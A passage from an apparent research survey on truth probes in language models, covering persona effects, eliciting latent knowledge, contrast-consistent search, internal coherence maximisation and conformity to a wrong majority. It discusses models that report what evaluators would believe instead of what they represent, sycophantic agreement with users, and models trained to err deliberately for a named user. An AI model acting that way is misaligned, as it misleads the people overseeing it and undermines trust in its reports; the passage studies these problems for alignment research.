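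The paper also doesn't state whether the figure comes from statements that the probe hadn't seen. The 15 personas have about 3,600 statements of the two kinds, while Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions. With fewer statements than dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any two groups, even random ones, so only accuracy on new statements would be informative.

Even if the probe detects more than wording, it might detect something other than past belief. Modern writers rarely mention phlogiston without adding that chemists abandoned it, so a present-day model could learn to represent "famous discarded theory" and "false" as separate properties. It would then distinguish a claim's history from its truth without estimating how many people had believed the claim. Models trained only on old text avoid this problem.

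Researchers could run better tests with the existing statements. They could train the probe on Darwin's claims and test it on Thucydides's, where recognising phlogiston would not help. They could also test it on true claims. A probe for past belief should separate natural selection, which Darwin accepted, from continental drift, which he would not have, but a probe for discarded theories should fail to, because neither has been discarded. The cleanest test would use the same statement and change only the period named in the prompt, from Victorian England to ancient Greece. A representation of past belief should then change for "The Sun orbits the Earth", which Darwin would have rejected and most ancient Greeks would have accepted.

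### When the model plays the believer

Most of the study concerns what happens when a model takes on a persona. To induce one, the researchers described the character in the prompt, supplied up to 32 biographical questions and answers, fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice, or used Open Character Training. This longer procedure trains a model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.

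The table shows how much each method changed the truth score of era-believed claims, minus the change for era-false ones. Llama's figures are in the probe's raw units, and Qwen's are fractions of the distance between an average false statement and an average true one.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B, raw units | Qwen 3 8B, fraction of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical facts | 0.46 | 0.033 |
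| Description in the prompt | 0.86 | 0.033 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.089 |
| Character training | 0.56 | 0.050 |

Every method shifted truth scores in favour of the old beliefs, but on Qwen the effect was always less than a tenth of the distance from false to true. On Llama, fine-tuning raised the average score of era-believed claims by only 0.05 on that scale, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for era-true claims. The models had clearly taken on the roles, since Llama identified itself as the character, such as Darwin, in all of its answers when the prompt described the character and in 98% after fine-tuning. Its truth scores still mostly matched the modern view.

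The exact effect sizes deserve little weight. An earlier data release, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), gives an effect of 2.56 raw units for biographical facts on Qwen at layer 20, while the final paper gives 1.18 at layer 24. The effect of biographical facts is also not entirely specific to the persona. On Llama at layer 30, facts about the wrong people produced about three-quarters of the effect that facts about the right people did, though on Qwen they produced none.

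#### Defending an old belief

To test how committed the models were to old beliefs, the researchers presented an old belief as the model's own earlier statement and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After fine-tuning, Llama stood by 14.2% of the era-believed claims and Qwen by 17.3%. Llama stood by only 0.5% of era-false claims but 64.9% of era-true ones, so it wasn't simply backing down whenever experts were mentioned. It also stood by old beliefs more often when their truth scores were higher, from about 7% of the time at one standard deviation below the average to 27% at one above.

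But a model can withdraw a claim without representing it as false. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the user challenged the fine-tuned Darwin about the aether, and it replied that it was "no physicist" and ought not to have spoken with such certainty. The researchers had described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so the model could have given this reply just by staying in character.

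Character training made the models much more likely to defend era-believed claims. Llama defended 62.3% of them and Qwen 41.6%. How far Llama's truth scores moved depends on the measurement. With the original probe, the gap between the two kinds of false claim at layer 56 grew by 0.04 of the distance from false to true. It grew by 0.20 with a probe retrained on the character-trained model, and by 0.39 with the original direction and a scale recalibrated on that model.

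The researchers considered whether the retrained probe might be reading a claim's era instead of its truth. They removed the direction that separates era-believed from era-false claims from the activations, and Llama kept 61% of the effect and Qwen 78%. Most of the shift therefore doesn't depend on that direction. But Llama's loss of 39% is surprisingly large, since the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.04 to 0.06. Let $w$ be the truth direction and $e$ the removed direction, both of length 1, and let $\Delta$ be the difference in activations that produces the effect. Removing $e$ changes the effect from

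$$w\cdot\Delta \quad\text{to}\quad w\cdot\Delta-(w\cdot e)(e\cdot\Delta)$$

The cosine $w\cdot e$ is small, but $e\cdot\Delta$ can be large because the researchers chose $e$ to separate exactly these claims. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore still affect each other's scores.

#### Truths that people once rejected

Playing a character might also lower the scores of claims that are true today but that the character would have rejected, such as continental drift. Sturgeon and colleagues compared such claims with era-true claims on Llama and found no significant gap, whether the persona came from prompting, biographical facts or fine-tuning (p = 0.14 to 0.70). They found no significant gap without a persona either.

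This null result is weaker than it looks, because the comparison used layer 30, and the researchers report elsewhere that their truth probe falls to chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama when they present statements in chat format. A probe that can't distinguish true statements from false ones would find no gap whatever the model represented. The two kinds of claim also differed in topic. At layer 56, where the probe works, fine-tuning again had no clear effect. Character training lowered the scores of once-rejected truths relative to era-true claims by 0.146 of the distance from false to true, but only when measured with the retrained probe. The model also denied modern truths in its answers 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

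#### Larger changes in another study

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger effects of role-play in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Some training prompts declared it "opposite day", so that the probe wouldn't just follow the answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

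The scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so factual answers were scored as non-factual. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun changed the scores very little.

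The two studies may be compatible. In the chakra conversation, the assistant had already made claims much like those in the test questions, whereas with a description of Darwin, the model had to infer what he thought about light. But the reversals make it harder to treat a truth score as the model's own judgment. Schouten and colleagues discuss the related criticism that a truth probe may detect what is judged true from another perspective.

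### Representing whose belief it is

Some researchers study perspectives directly, using stories in which a character's belief can differ from reality. In one story from Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B to predict whether a statement about the milk was true and, separately, whether Noor would think it true. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at Noor's belief, but some in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

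This design avoids much of the wording problem in the historical study. Noor's belief depends on a combination of what she sees and what the statement claims, so a linear classifier that only counts words can't predict it.

Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations of the best heads towards "true according to the character, false in reality". Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while random shifts had no effect. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 85% when the character knew the truth. DeepSeek-7B also improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, so the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. Representations of other people's beliefs also seem to be fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that they change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while representations of reality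 are fairly stable.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models prompts stating, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, then asked for one colour or the other. One component of the activations held a colour, and changing it altered answers about belief and about reality almost equally. Two other components, active at the end of the question, determined whether the model reported Anna's belief or the real colour.

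Those two components were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.28, but removing each one gave stronger evidence that they are separate. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief component cut accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality component cut accuracy on questions about the real colour from 100% to 2.2%. For both kinds of question, removing the other component had almost no effect. In a Qwen model, a belief component found with the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it wasn't detecting only that one verb.

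Steele and colleagues also found that a linear probe at the word naming the colour classified perfectly whether the sentence described a belief or reality, yet the component that controlled the colour in the answer didn't distinguish the two. Similarly, even an accurate probe for era-believed claims may not show that the model uses that distinction when it answers.

In these studies, as in KaBLE, the prompt supplies the belief. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment in which the model had to learn the belief in training. After training on invented documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim, the model acted as though it believed the claim only when the prompt called it Qwen3. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that models could come to believe claims that the training documents flagged as false. Apparently a model can sometimes learn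 that a particular party holds a false belief without adopting the belief in general. However, the experiment involved only one character and measured behaviour, not activations.

Researchers could apply the method of Steele and colleagues to beliefs learned in training. They could ask a model what Victorian physicists thought about how light travels, and what physicists think now. If removing one component damaged the answers about the Victorians but not those about current physicists, and had the same effect for other past eras and topics, the model would be using a representation of past belief that is separate from truth.

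## Extracting knowledge when the human labels are wrong

Most of the truth probes described so far were trained on statements labelled true or false. This works for simple facts such as capital cities. On a question that most people get wrong, the labels may contain the same mistake, and a probe that fits them well will repeat it. Researchers have therefore tried to get correct answers from models without using labels, or by using labels that are reliable only on easy questions.

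### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Developers want a model to report what it knows, even about facts they can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who named it eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of reporter that the 2021 report distinguished. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

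Suppose people label 1,000 claims and get 970 right, and the model represents all 1,000 correctly. A direct translator agrees with 970 of the labels and a human simulator agrees with all of them, so training on the labels favours the simulator. Removing the 30 wrong labels only leaves the two reporters tied, because both fit the remaining 970 perfectly. They differ only on new claims that people misjudge, such as the one about learning styles, and those are the claims a reporter is needed for.

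Popular misconceptions are an easier version of this problem because experts can supply the right labels for settled cases. Researchers can therefore use these cases to test methods meant for questions where nobody has the right labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that uses no labels. It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, the method records the model's activations for both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

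A linear probe then gives the two texts for question $i$ the probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ of being true. Training chooses the probe's direction to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so it is also zero for a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5. The second term penalises this, because it is zero only when the probe gives one of the two answers a probability of zero.

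Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

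So the method can find correct answers that a model doesn't give. But the datasets covered questions such as whether a film review is positive or what topic a text is about, and there are no popular misconceptions about such questions.

The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", because swapping the two ends leaves the loss almost unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. On a test made entirely of popular misconceptions, this would hide a complete failure, because a probe that tracked popularity would get every question wrong but score 100% after the swap.

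### Substituting popularity for truth

The loss has no term for truth, so one can compute it for a probe that tracks popularity instead. Let $s$ be the share of people who accept a claim, and suppose that everyone else accepts its negation. If the probe outputs these shares, then $p^+ = s$ and $p^- = 1-s$. The first term of the loss is zero and the second is $\min\{s,\,1-s\}^2$. The table applies this to claims from the survey by Macdonald and colleagues.

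| Claim | Share of the public who accept it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| We use our brains 24 hours a day | 94% | 0.0036 |
| People learn better in their preferred style | 93% | 0.0049 |
| We use only 10% of our brains | 36% | 0.1296 |
| Boys have bigger brains than girls, on average | 32% | 0.1024 |
| The brain shuts down during sleep | 1% | 0.0001 |

A truth probe that was right about every claim and 90% confident would have a loss of 0.01 on each. The popularity probe has a lower loss than that on the three claims where opinion is lopsided, including the false one about learning styles. Its loss is higher on the two claims that divide people, but still below 0.2, the minimum for a probe that can't tell the two answers apart. Having some undecided people wouldn't change the loss much. If a tenth of the public had no opinion, the first term would rise from zero to 0.01.

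If the model represents popularity as a yes-or-no property, namely whether most people accept the claim, a probe for that property has a loss of zero on every claim, even when opinion is closely divided. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the same holds for any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, however arbitrary, because setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms of the loss zero. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that one can convert any probe into one that sorts the questions in any other way without changing its loss.

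Logical tests beyond consistency under negation might help rule out popular opinion when people are fairly divided, because the majority's views on different claims can then be inconsistent with each other. This can't happen when agreement is high. If 94% of people accept one claim and 93% accept another, at least 87% accept both. The additional tests would therefore be least useful against errors that nearly everyone shares.

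These proofs show that misleading probes exist but leave open whether training will find them. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a linear probe may not be able to express an arbitrary property of the questions. The property it finds depends on which ones are prominent in the activations, so the method would favour truth over popularity only if the model represented truth more prominently.

### How many truth-like features there are

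Burns accepted that a model might have several features that behave like truth, including one for what people would say, but expected there to be few of them. Representing whether an arbitrary claim is true, or whether people would think so, may be useful to a model, but representing whether Bill Gates would agree rarely would be. If so, researchers could list the candidates by repeatedly searching for low-loss features that are uncorrelated with those already found. They would then need only a little more information to choose the right one.

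Farquhar and colleagues think there are many more candidates. They argue that a model would predict internet text better if it represented the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions.

This disagreement matters less for popular errors, because what people believe is a candidate on either view. The number of candidates also has little effect on how many labels are needed. If there are $N$ yes-or-no candidates and each pair disagrees on about half the claims tested, each reliable label eliminates about half of the remaining candidates. Finding the right one therefore takes roughly $\log_2 N$ labels, or one for two candidates and ten for a thousand. Real probes can mix several features, so they would need more. The labels also have to be for claims on which the candidates disagree, such as the one about learning styles.

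#### Probes that return Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also showed that the method can find the wrong feature in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added a sentence to each review saying that Alice thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. Contrast-consistent search then found probes that predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data did the same. A probe trained with correct labels still worked, so the activations did contain the right answer.

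As the researchers note, the probes in this experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text. Another of their experiments avoids that problem. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which it said she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. The model then read a new text about a company that Alice had not classified. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the answer that Alice would have given, although they were right about other topics. They differed from the remaining probes only in their random starting values. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answer.

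This is closer to a popular misconception, because Alice's error is coherent and the model has to infer it. But the model learned of her bias from the prompt, whereas models learn about popular misconceptions in training.

The method's accuracy on TruthfulQA also depended on the prompt. It was poor with a plain prompt and improved when the prompt began with an instruction to take questions literally and not fall for common myths. If a probe were detecting the model's knowledge, such an instruction shouldn't matter. The instruction may make the expert answer more prominent in the activations, as the persona hypothesis would predict.

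### Models that err only for Bob

In these experiments, researchers knew the right answer and changed only the prompt. Mallen and Belrose went further in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. They found that simple probes could still recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

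In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on eleven tasks with two models of different designs, each with about three billion parameters. They trained probes with correct labels on easy questions that named Alice, then tested them on hard questions that named Bob. The test included only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUROC of 1 means the probe's output matches the truth and 0 means it matches Bob's answers. The probes scored above 0.7 on both models. Contrast-consistent search and another method that uses no labels did worse than the methods that use labels.

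Bob's errors are coherent, like popular misconceptions. The probes' success is therefore good evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer while the model gives a predictable wrong one, and that labels from elsewhere can help find the right answer.

The setup is easier than the original problem in two ways. During fine-tuning, the models saw many correct answers to questions of the same type, so training strongly favored computing them. The probe also learned from examples on which Bob would have disagreed with the labels. A stricter version would make Bob right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones, and train the probe only on the easy ones. Both reporters would then fit the training labels, as they do when people label only the claims they understand.

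### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to improve on contrast-consistent search by asking more of the labels than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy for the model to predict from the others. Given a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

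$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

Here $P$ is the model's own probability for the label, $I(D)$ counts contradictions (such as two different answers to one question both labelled true), and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. Researchers can then train the model on the final labels.

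The table gives the percentage of right answers on three tasks. The last column is for models that learned from correct labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

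#### Misconceptions without labels

The most relevant result is on TruthfulQA, where a model given no labels separated true answers from common misconceptions almost as well as one that had learned from correct labels. This would be unexpected if popular belief were a more prominent feature than truth, because labelling the misconceptions true would then give a more predictable set of labels.

Wen and colleagues strengthened the evidence for this result by starting the search with labels that were all wrong, using Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, such labels mark misconceptions as true and their corrections as false, roughly as a popularity probe would. Accuracy fell only moderately, so the search must usually have moved away from the popular labels and towards the correct ones.

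There are other explanations, though. A search for predictable labels would readily exploit surface patterns in TruthfulQA's answers, such as negations and hedging. The model might also have memorised the answers, since the questions had been online for years. Wen and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain much, partly because the model was right only about 60% of the time when asked without examples. The surface patterns are harder to dismiss, but repeating the experiment on answers matched for length, hedging and negation would show how much they contribute.

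The method also offers no general protection against popular errors. Labels that follow popular opinion can be free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another. Suppose that, on 1,000 claims, the model would predict each label with probability 0.95 if the labels followed popularity and 0.90 if they followed truth. The sum of logarithms would then favour popularity by

$$1000\,(\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.90) \approx 54$$

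which makes the popular labels about $e^{54}$ times as probable. With so many examples, a slight difference in how well the model predicts two concepts becomes decisive. The method would be equally decisive in the other direction if truth were slightly more predictable.

#### Beating human labellers

The blog task tests whether the method can outperform the people who would otherwise supply labels. Each pair contains one post by a man and one by a woman, based on the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five annotators judged 100 test pairs and were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the method. The annotators' labels for the 48 training pairs were only 53.8% accurate, and prompting the model with them failed to bring out what it could do.

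This is one of the few experiments in which the right answers don't come from experts. Nobody needed to judge the evidence to decide who wrote a post, so the model can't have succeeded by representing an expert consensus. But the training text presumably contains no popular opinion about these posts either. The task shows that a model can have useful knowledge that human labellers lack, but not that this knowledge would outweigh a wrong answer the model had read thousands of times.

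#### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method should fail. They imagined someone who preferred any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. A mention of the sun is easy to detect, but the model doesn't associate it with a better poem.

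The same could happen to an expert minority view. If a model represents how specialists assess a claim but mainly associates "true" with what people commonly say, a search for the most natural meaning of "true" would miss the specialists' assessment. The TruthfulQA result suggests that this doesn't happen with well-known misconceptions. It is weaker evidence about claims that only a few researchers have examined, because there may be no articles debunking the popular view.

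### When another feature is more prominent

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods still work when another feature is more prominent than truth. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or an unusual tense.

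The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view was the most prominent of the three features. This is a little worrying for the question of minority views, because popular opinion is much more like a professor's opinion than like extra punctuation.

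They also tested features that occur naturally in text, using political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. But nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, in comments on news sites, most methods identified toxic comments about as well as sexually explicit ones, or better, even when the prompt asked for the explicit ones.

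Instead of internal coherence maximisation, the researchers tested a method that repeatedly relabels examples using the model's earlier labels. This method takes less compute, and they report that it is about as accurate. They didn't test popularity, but political leaning may be a useful comparison because both describe who would agree with a claim, and learning both would help a model predict ordinary text.

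#### Claims with no agreed answer

Open cases raise a different problem, because a good method should be less confident about them. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The maths solutions should get scores near the extremes, and the political claims should get scores in the middle. The researchers measured

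$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for the maths solutions and $X$ is an equal mixture of scores for both kinds of text. The ratio is near 1 if only the maths scores vary and 0.5 if the two kinds have identical scores. All the methods tested, apart from those given correct labels, scored below 0.6, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Some methods got low scores because they had only learned to tell mathematics from politics. Others were confident about the political claims. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, also reports that the relabelling method marked all the politically liberal answers correct. Claims about values differ from open scientific questions, where one side will eventually turn out to be right. Still, if a method treats opinion as settled fact, there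 is little reason to trust its confidence about a scientific dispute.

#### Two remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, ensembling, combines up to 256 probes in the hope that some track the right feature. One version adds each probe to the running total if it agrees with that total on more than half the examples, and subtracts it otherwise. Another gives more weight to probes that do better on an easy labelled task. The second remedy trains a single probe on the loss from contrast-consistent search plus an ordinary loss on easy labelled examples. These examples were Marks and Tegmark's comparisons of two numbers.

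Both remedies helped only sometimes. Ensembles built from the directions along which the activations vary most were the only methods that followed accuracy instead of political leaning on the fact-checked statements, but they didn't help with the news comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed an earlier remedy, which groups similar pairs of activations and normalises each group separately to remove prominent features unrelated to knowledge. Canavan and colleagues found that it didn't appreciably change the effect of the professor's opinion.

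Popularity would be especially hard for these remedies to remove. Everyone agrees that 71 is larger than 58, so a popularity probe would fit the easy examples as well as a truth probe does. Adding those examples to the loss wouldn't favour either probe, and using them to weight an ensemble would give both the same weight. Weighting probes by agreement could make the problem worse if most of them tracked popularity, because any probe that disagreed with the majority on more than half the examples would get a negative weight. As with supervised probes, the easy labelled set would need to include claims on which truth and popularity conflict.

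### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The experiments don't show whether a better training method could guarantee a direct translator. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on a model's answers alone can't guarantee one.

In Friedl and colleagues' setup, a model answers questions about a variable $Y$, such as whether a piece of code is correct. An evaluator sees some evidence and forms a best guess $E$ about $Y$. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. They call an answer honest if it is the value of $Y$ to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if that value is wrong. An "evaluation simulator", which generalises the human simulator, instead gives its prediction of $E$.

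#### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers training that includes wrong evaluations. A mistake is learnable if the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth, given everything that the model observes, $o$:

$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid o)\ \neq\ \arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid o)$$

If training includes learnable mistakes, every model that maximises its reward throughout training is an evaluation simulator. This is because rewards depend only on matching the evaluator, so the answer with the highest expected reward is always the evaluator's most likely one, even when the model believes a different answer.

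The learning-styles claim fits this condition well. If a random member of the American public evaluates the answer, calling the claim true earns an average reward of 0.93 and calling it false earns 0.07. The ten-per-cent claim doesn't fit, although 36% of the same public accept it. Calling it false earns 0.64, so the honest answer still earns more. Information about the evaluator could reverse this. If the model could identify its evaluator as a member of a group like the Brazilian graduates, 59% of whom accepted the claim, it would earn more by calling the claim true.

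The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent that performs optimally under enough different conditions must have an accurate model of its environment. The evaluation simulator in Theorem 5.1 therefore has the right answer in its model of the world but gives the evaluator's answer. Under these idealised conditions, the two answers would be separate inside the simulator, and a method that read its internal states could in principle recover the right one.

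#### When every evaluation in training is correct

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where developers have removed all the mistakes. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A reward for telling the truth and a reward for matching the evaluator then favour the same answers throughout training. If the training method does not favour one model over another that does equally well, it may produce an evaluation simulator, which will give wrong answers wherever the evaluator would. This is a formal version of the tie on 970 correct labels.

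#### The assumptions

The theorems apply to idealised models. "Robustly capable" means that a model gives the best possible answers under every condition considered, which no real model does. Theorem 5.1 inherits conditions from Richens and Everitt's result. It holds for almost all environments in which the best answers depend on the circumstances and the model's answers affect nothing except its reward. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the model is never mistaken about what it observes, and that it gives single best guesses rather than probabilities.

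Some of these assumptions favor the developers. A real model may not represent a disputed question in the terms people use, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Theorem 5.1 also assumes perfect capability, so its conclusion is stronger than what we should expect of present models. A model that can't predict its evaluators well might do best by telling the truth even when some of them are predictably wrong.

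#### What remains possible

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce a simulator. It doesn't give a probability, and it wouldn't apply to a training method that somehow favoured honest models, because such a method wouldn't be indifferent in the required sense. Friedl and colleagues also limit their claim to training that depends only on behaviour, and they suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal states, to provide feedback. The theorem wouldn't cover that kind of training, but the underlying difficulty would remain, because if people label the examples for a probe, the probe can learn what people would think, for the same reason that a model can.

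Developers can also narrow the range of possible simulators by training on settled misconceptions with expert labels. This would penalise a model that simulated the public, but not one that simulated experts, because experts are right on settled cases. On an open question, where most experts may be wrong, a model that simulated experts could again answer differently from one that reported what it knew.

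Harris and colleagues propose telling the model how reliable each evaluation is. In one experiment, a model learned to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, with rewards that partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which the model had never encountered. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The results varied a lot, and in three of the nine training runs the model's tendency to agree didn't fall.

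Researchers could label evaluations in the same way, as coming from the public, teachers or specialists, then ask the model how someone better informed than any of them would answer. The addition experiment gives some reason to think a model could extrapolate like this when it can work out the answer itself. For a disputed scientific claim, the model would need to have drawn a conclusion from the evidence that its evaluators had not drawn. Describing an ideal evaluator would also have to bring out that conclusion rather than the model's best guess at what a respected specialist would say.

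## A wrong majority or a lone expert in the prompt

Researchers can test how a majority in the prompt affects a model by asking it a question by itself, then asking again after showing it the same wrong answer from several peers, and checking whether its answer changes. They can also vary how many peers disagree and how expert they seem. This comparison is possible because the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. A majority in the training text does change them, so researchers can't ask the trained model what it would have answered without that majority.

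These experiments can show whether a model that repeats the majority's answer still represents the grounds for its own answer, and how it weighs the size of a majority against expertise. Most of them use only questions the model already gets right, so they can't show whether a correct minority view survives training.

What a model learned in training affects how well it resists misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context, such as peers agreeing on a wrong name, cut its accuracy to 33.8%. They then scored each fact by how often the model was right about it and about related facts, such as other details of the same person's career. In a test with misleading peers, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the top-scoring 35% of facts and by 28.8% for the bottom 35%. This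 resembles Krestnikov's finding that a false rule did worse when it conflicted with other results. But people with well-known careers also appear in more text, so the score may partly reflect how often they are mentioned.

### Reading a step that nobody states

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined models' activations as the models gave in to a wrong majority. They used questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família. The model has to work out "Spain", which Ni and Zou call the bridge, before it can answer "Madrid". It first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted peers all say "Rome". The design follows Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a volunteer heard actors unanimously misjudge the length of a line. Nobody in the transcript mentions Spain, so if the activations contain "Spain" when the model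 is about to say "Rome", the model has worked it out for itself.

To look for the bridge, Ni and Zou used a method called the Jacobian lens. In its last step, a model multiplies its final activations by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the activations $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer $\ell$. The Jacobian lens first converts them into the form that the final layer $L$ uses:

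$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $J_\ell$ is the average effect, over ordinary text, that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. A high score means the activations would typically push the model towards outputting that token.

Ni and Zou recorded a hit when the bridge ranked among the top 100 tokens, out of at least 128,000. The retention score is the hit rate for the original bridge minus the hit rate for an unrelated one, averaged over layers chosen in advance. The table shows retention only for cases where the model gave in. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answer with "(answer submitted)".

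| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Retention | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the earlier answer visible, three of the four models clearly retained the bridge, while the logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the same cases. But a model that has its earlier answer, "Madrid", in its context might work backwards from it to "Spain". Hiding the answer rules this out, and all four models, including Llama, then retained the bridge. Deleting the earlier turn altogether gave scores between 0.21 and 0.50.

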